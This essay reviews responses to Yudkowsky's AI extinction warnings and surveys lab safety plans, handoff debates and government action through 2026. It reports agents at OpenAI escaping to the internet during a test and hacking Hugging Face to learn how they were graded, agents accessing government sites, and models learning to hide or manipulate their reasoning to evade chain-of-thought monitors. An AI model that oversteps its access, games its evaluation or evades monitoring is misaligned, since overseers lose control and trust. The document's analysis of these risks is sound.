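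Most people on the EA Forum already knew Yudkowsky's opinions, but many worried about how strangers would react to them. Some feared that he would damage the field's credibility, or that people would stop listening to warnings if a few years passed without a disaster. To find out how outsiders would respond, a member called lilly sent the essay to four friends who had no connection with AI or effective altruism. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts believed it, developers should slow down drastically. Another agreed that a powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving technology was dangerous, but found the essay overwrought and noticed gaps in the argument. The four friends were more willing to consider the idea than the laughter in the briefing room would suggest, though lilly acknowledged that their reactions were very weak evidence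 about the public.

An AI developer on the forum objected to Yudkowsky's claim that many researchers expect a catastrophe but continue their work. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be," the developer wrote, adding that people in the field work on AI because they expect it to do great good. Bensinger said he knew of many who thought AGI was likely to kill everyone and were advancing it anyway. Another member, who often talked to staff at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, hadn't met anyone working on AGI who put the chance above 50 percent; estimates usually ranged from 0.1 to 10 percent. If that is typical, Yudkowsky exaggerated how many insiders shared his expectations, although 10 percent is still a remarkably high risk for people to accept in their own work.

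### The book and its critics

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which brought the same message to a mass audience. The title includes the condition that Doocy left out, that somebody has to build the AI first, but omits the essay's "under present conditions". The New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), uses the essay's slogan in its title.

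Reviewers were responding to the book's argument, so their objections apply to the essay only where the two overlap. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but warns that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Kraus (2025) called the case unsettled in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares offered a series of thought experiments instead of the extraordinary evidence their claim required.

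A year after the book's publication, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) looked back on its reception in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. The book had been an instant bestseller, praised by people as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January 2026. The three writers also recounted a summer in which AI agents got loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies. The book reached far more people in power than Doocy's question had.

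In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that the people trying to slow AI have only sped it up. Sam Altman had made a similar claim before the essay appeared. Bhaimiya reported that he said, perhaps as a jab, that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

Others question the motives of the people giving the warnings. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* names Yudkowsky among people who make their living by selling panic. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, accuses executives of drawing attention away from data centres and AI weapons while they get rich. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction. It is easier to suspect a chief executive with something to sell than Yudkowsky, who wants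 to close the industry down. A motive would not show that the warning is false in either case.

Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, attacks the remedy instead. Yudkowsky had not explained how governments would enforce his ban. In June 2026 MIRI's governance team listed 28 ways to detect violations of a ban on advanced AI research, including polygraphs, sting operations and software that monitors employees. Weiss-Blatt considers this authoritarian, and describes researchers who would never know which of their colleagues was an informant. The objection has force because a ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on large data centers, though listing possible methods isn't the same as demanding all of them. Weiss-Blatt is criticizing MIRI and the wider movement, and draws the evidence from their later proposals rather than from the 2023 essay.

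By 2026, employees of AI companies were themselves warning that AI could kill everyone. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Wennerberg doesn't judge whether such predictions are true, but thinks insiders communicate them badly, either presenting them like fun facts or burying them under paragraphs of qualifications. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres seem so disconnected.

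## Is there a plan now, and is anyone better prepared?

The leading laboratories have published much more about safety since March 2023 than before, although most of it develops ideas they already had. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to carry out the "homework" plan by building an automated alignment researcher, and to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, ten months after the team started, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike publicly complained that the company had put products ahead of safety.

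In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They propose to train models to behave well, using other AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In case the training fails, developers would also monitor each model and restrict what it can access. After this, nobody could fairly write that DeepMind had "no plan at all". But the paper is a research agenda, and it mainly covers AI at the level of the most skilled people, which a superintelligence would far exceed.

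### Rules for stopping

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both published later in 2023, were attempts to set the stopping point that the companies' earlier documents lacked. Under both, the company tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the company needs stronger safeguards before it goes further.

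In the summer of 2026 a panel of outside experts assessed the current versions for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They judged Anthropic's the most detailed, with risk tiers, threat models, an officer responsible for the policy and outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. Few of the thresholds are numerical, so outsiders can't tell what test result would make a company act.

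The companies have a reason for this, since a company that stops alone may only give the lead to someone less careful, as Reid Hoffman argued in 2023. But a model doesn't become safer when a competitor builds a similar one, and a rule that stops applying when competitors ignore it offers little protection in a race.

### What the grades measure

The institute's panel had seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter. They graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, although not every reviewer graded every domain. The existential safety domain has four indicators: whether a company has a credible strategy for catastrophic risks, whether it monitors and controls the models it uses internally, what safety research it publishes, and how much it supports outside researchers. In this domain, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and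 Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F.

Only one of those four indicators is about having a plan, and the reviewers were harsher about it than the grades suggest. They found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and earned their higher marks for their research and their support for outsiders. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". That is hard to reconcile with the finding of no strategy, but the panel seems to have used "strategy" much as Yudkowsky used "plan", to mean one good enough to rely on. A reviewer also objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention".

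The Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter, so it isn't a neutral party. Its staff chose the indicators and collected the evidence, though the outside reviewers decided the grades. Most of the evidence is public, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The staff acknowledge that it is hard to tell a company with a poor strategy from one that discloses little. This makes the grades of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which didn't answer, less certain than those of the top three, which did. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so it doesn't include the frankest statement by a lab's chief scientist.

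### OpenAI's chief scientist on being prepared

That September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he was concerned that "no one is prepared" for what will follow if machine intelligence keeps rising this fast. His wording is close to Yudkowsky's "We are not prepared." He also believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

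Pachocki thinks the basic difficulty is generalisation, meaning how an AI system applies what it learned in training to new situations. In one of the two methods he describes that developers now use to train models to behave well, an AI judge scores a model's actions against written principles, and the good ones are rewarded. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking into systems they should not have touched.

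The other way is to build good behaviour through the text a model first learns from. The danger with this approach comes later, when developers train the model hard to reach difficult goals. It can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Neither method is reliable, so Pachocki considers checking their results arguably more important than the methods. OpenAI's main tool for this is chain-of-thought monitoring. Its models work through problems in written steps, and OpenAI tries to reward or punish only the outcome, not the steps. A model therefore has no direct incentive to leave bad intentions out of the steps, and people or other AI systems can read them for warning signs. But Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, are getting better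 at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

He proposes building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment, and finding ways to keep people involved as AI systems improve themselves. For each more capable generation, developers would have to make a safety case, an argued demonstration that the risk is acceptable. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce minimum standards. He also says OpenAI will, on its own, hold back further scaling "as needed", but he doesn't say what test result would make that necessary.

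Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to find a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI, so they would have to rely on that AI before they had a theory for judging how far to trust it. In 2022 Leike and his co-authors at OpenAI answered a similar worry by arguing that checking research is much easier than producing it. Pachocki puts his hopes in monitoring, though he says the best monitoring tool is getting weaker. He is hopeful that researchers can repair it, partly by training monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning.

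### The argument over handoff

If AI systems are to do AI research, people also have to decide what else to leave to them. Handoff means letting AI systems take over this research, or wider decisions, from humans. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged the audience to reject it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). When he published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he added that he was speaking for himself and not necessarily for OpenAI.

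Some people do think this way. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a laboratory employee who expects a benevolent AI to rule over humanity for good. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists, and he fears extinction more. Others support handing control to AI on principle. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, argues that AI systems able to reflect on philosophy would be more likely than humans to answer the great moral questions correctly, and less likely to make a terrible mistake. It answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that the default course could disenfranchise far more beings, including digital minds.

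Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concludes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that "The Plan is No Plan." He thinks most company leaders know that handoff is a bad solution but have nothing better. He argues that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, either involves something worse or is so unstable that it would fall apart.

Staff at the laboratories have given different answers. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, denied that he shares Ball's silent consensus. Boaz Barak of OpenAI offered an alternative. In Mowshowitz's summary, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and would keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that no misaligned system became strong enough to endanger the world. Barak accepts that this will fail on the present course. It needs a limit on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way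 to set or enforce one. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon was less hopeful about resisting handoff. He wrote that it "is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever they first intended.

Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent but doesn't count it as a plan. That is too harsh by the standard Rob Bensinger set out for MIRI in 2022. Barak states his assumptions clearly enough for a critic to find the weak step, and Barak found it himself. He still lacks an engineering plan, because nobody knows how to carry out that step.

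The best-known reply came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, after Axios reported on 25 November a common view inside the company that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will", but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wants meaningful human supervision when AI systems build their successors. Sam Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, arguing that every company was selling products that automate ever more work.

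Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handoff is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. In one relevant passage of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, according to the blog post *All Watched Over* (2026), Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems decide how to divide resources among humans, while stressing how unsure he was. That passage is speculation, and Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, so the denial is credible. But it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's criticism. He accepts that the companies don't want handoff, and asks what they would do instead.

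Lovely (2026) makes a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Amodei says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, but nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. The objection applies equally to Altman and everyone else in the race.

### Plans to buy time

Barak's missing step is what Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, calls capability restraint. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he defines it as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He considers it as necessary as progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risks.

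The most detailed proposal for restraint comes from outside the laboratories. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies have to make all their AI research public so that governments can see what is happening and enforce limits. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly together. Larsen and colleagues present Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. They wrote a scenario because they think most AI policies turn out to be unworkable once somebody describes in detail how they would succeed. They think the industry has "no remotely adequate plan".

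This comes closer than anything the laboratories have published to the kind of plan Yudkowsky said was missing, although he wanted to stop large training runs and Larsen's group would let companies continue under supervision. Its supplements on verification, secret projects and alignment research give critics plenty to examine. One weakness is that a deal in 2029 may come too late. The writers think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years of 2026, and it could arrive in the first three. They say this is why they want something like the plan soon. Publishing all research could also help anyone who wanted to build a superintelligence secretly, so the plan depends heavily on verification. Niall Ferguson's comparison with the Baruch Plan applies too, because none of this can work until the rival powers agree.

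Amodei wants a smaller change. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, connect his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with the worry that safety work isn't keeping up with capabilities. In the essay's second part, from November, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect established companies from competition. Yudkowsky's objection would be that 90 days is half the length of the moratorium he thought far too short. Amodei's delay would recur with each large advance, which makes it more useful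 than a single pause, but he offers no evidence that alignment researchers could finish the necessary work in each interval.

### How much time is left

Yudkowsky's estimate of thirty years, counted from the essay, runs to 2053, while the range in *AI 2040* ends in 2036. If the work needed only a tenth of the thirty years, it would have ended in March 2026, but Pachocki still considered alignment unsolved six months later. Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that progress can continue at its present speed until AI systems drive their own development.

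AI systems already do much of the work of developing AI. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of research for every workday by a person (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). By June, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏*). Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

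These figures are a better measure of activity than of progress. Fortune (2026) noted that people at OpenAI had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Researchers handed very little of the high-level planning to the agents, and people still decided which results to pursue.

Paul Christiano had expected automation to speed up alignment research too. Pachocki's essay provides some support for this, since he describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he also observes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. It is very hard to measure whether a model will behave well in an unfamiliar situation, so alignment may gain less from automation than capabilities do. Pachocki warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

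### What governments have done

Governments now have more experience with advanced AI than they had in 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI safety. The federal order shows that a government can stop a product quickly, but Yudkowsky was concerned about training, and a company can train and use a dangerous model without releasing it.

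The federal approach to the companies' own conduct has been much looser. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives their reports or can punish them. A few days before the signing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

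No treaty limits how powerful an AI system anyone may train. At the UN Security Council in September, Altman asked for international oversight, and Pachocki wants governments to make coordination between countries a top priority. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a slowdown or pause under some conditions. But the Future of Life Institute noted in July that each wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None had said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.
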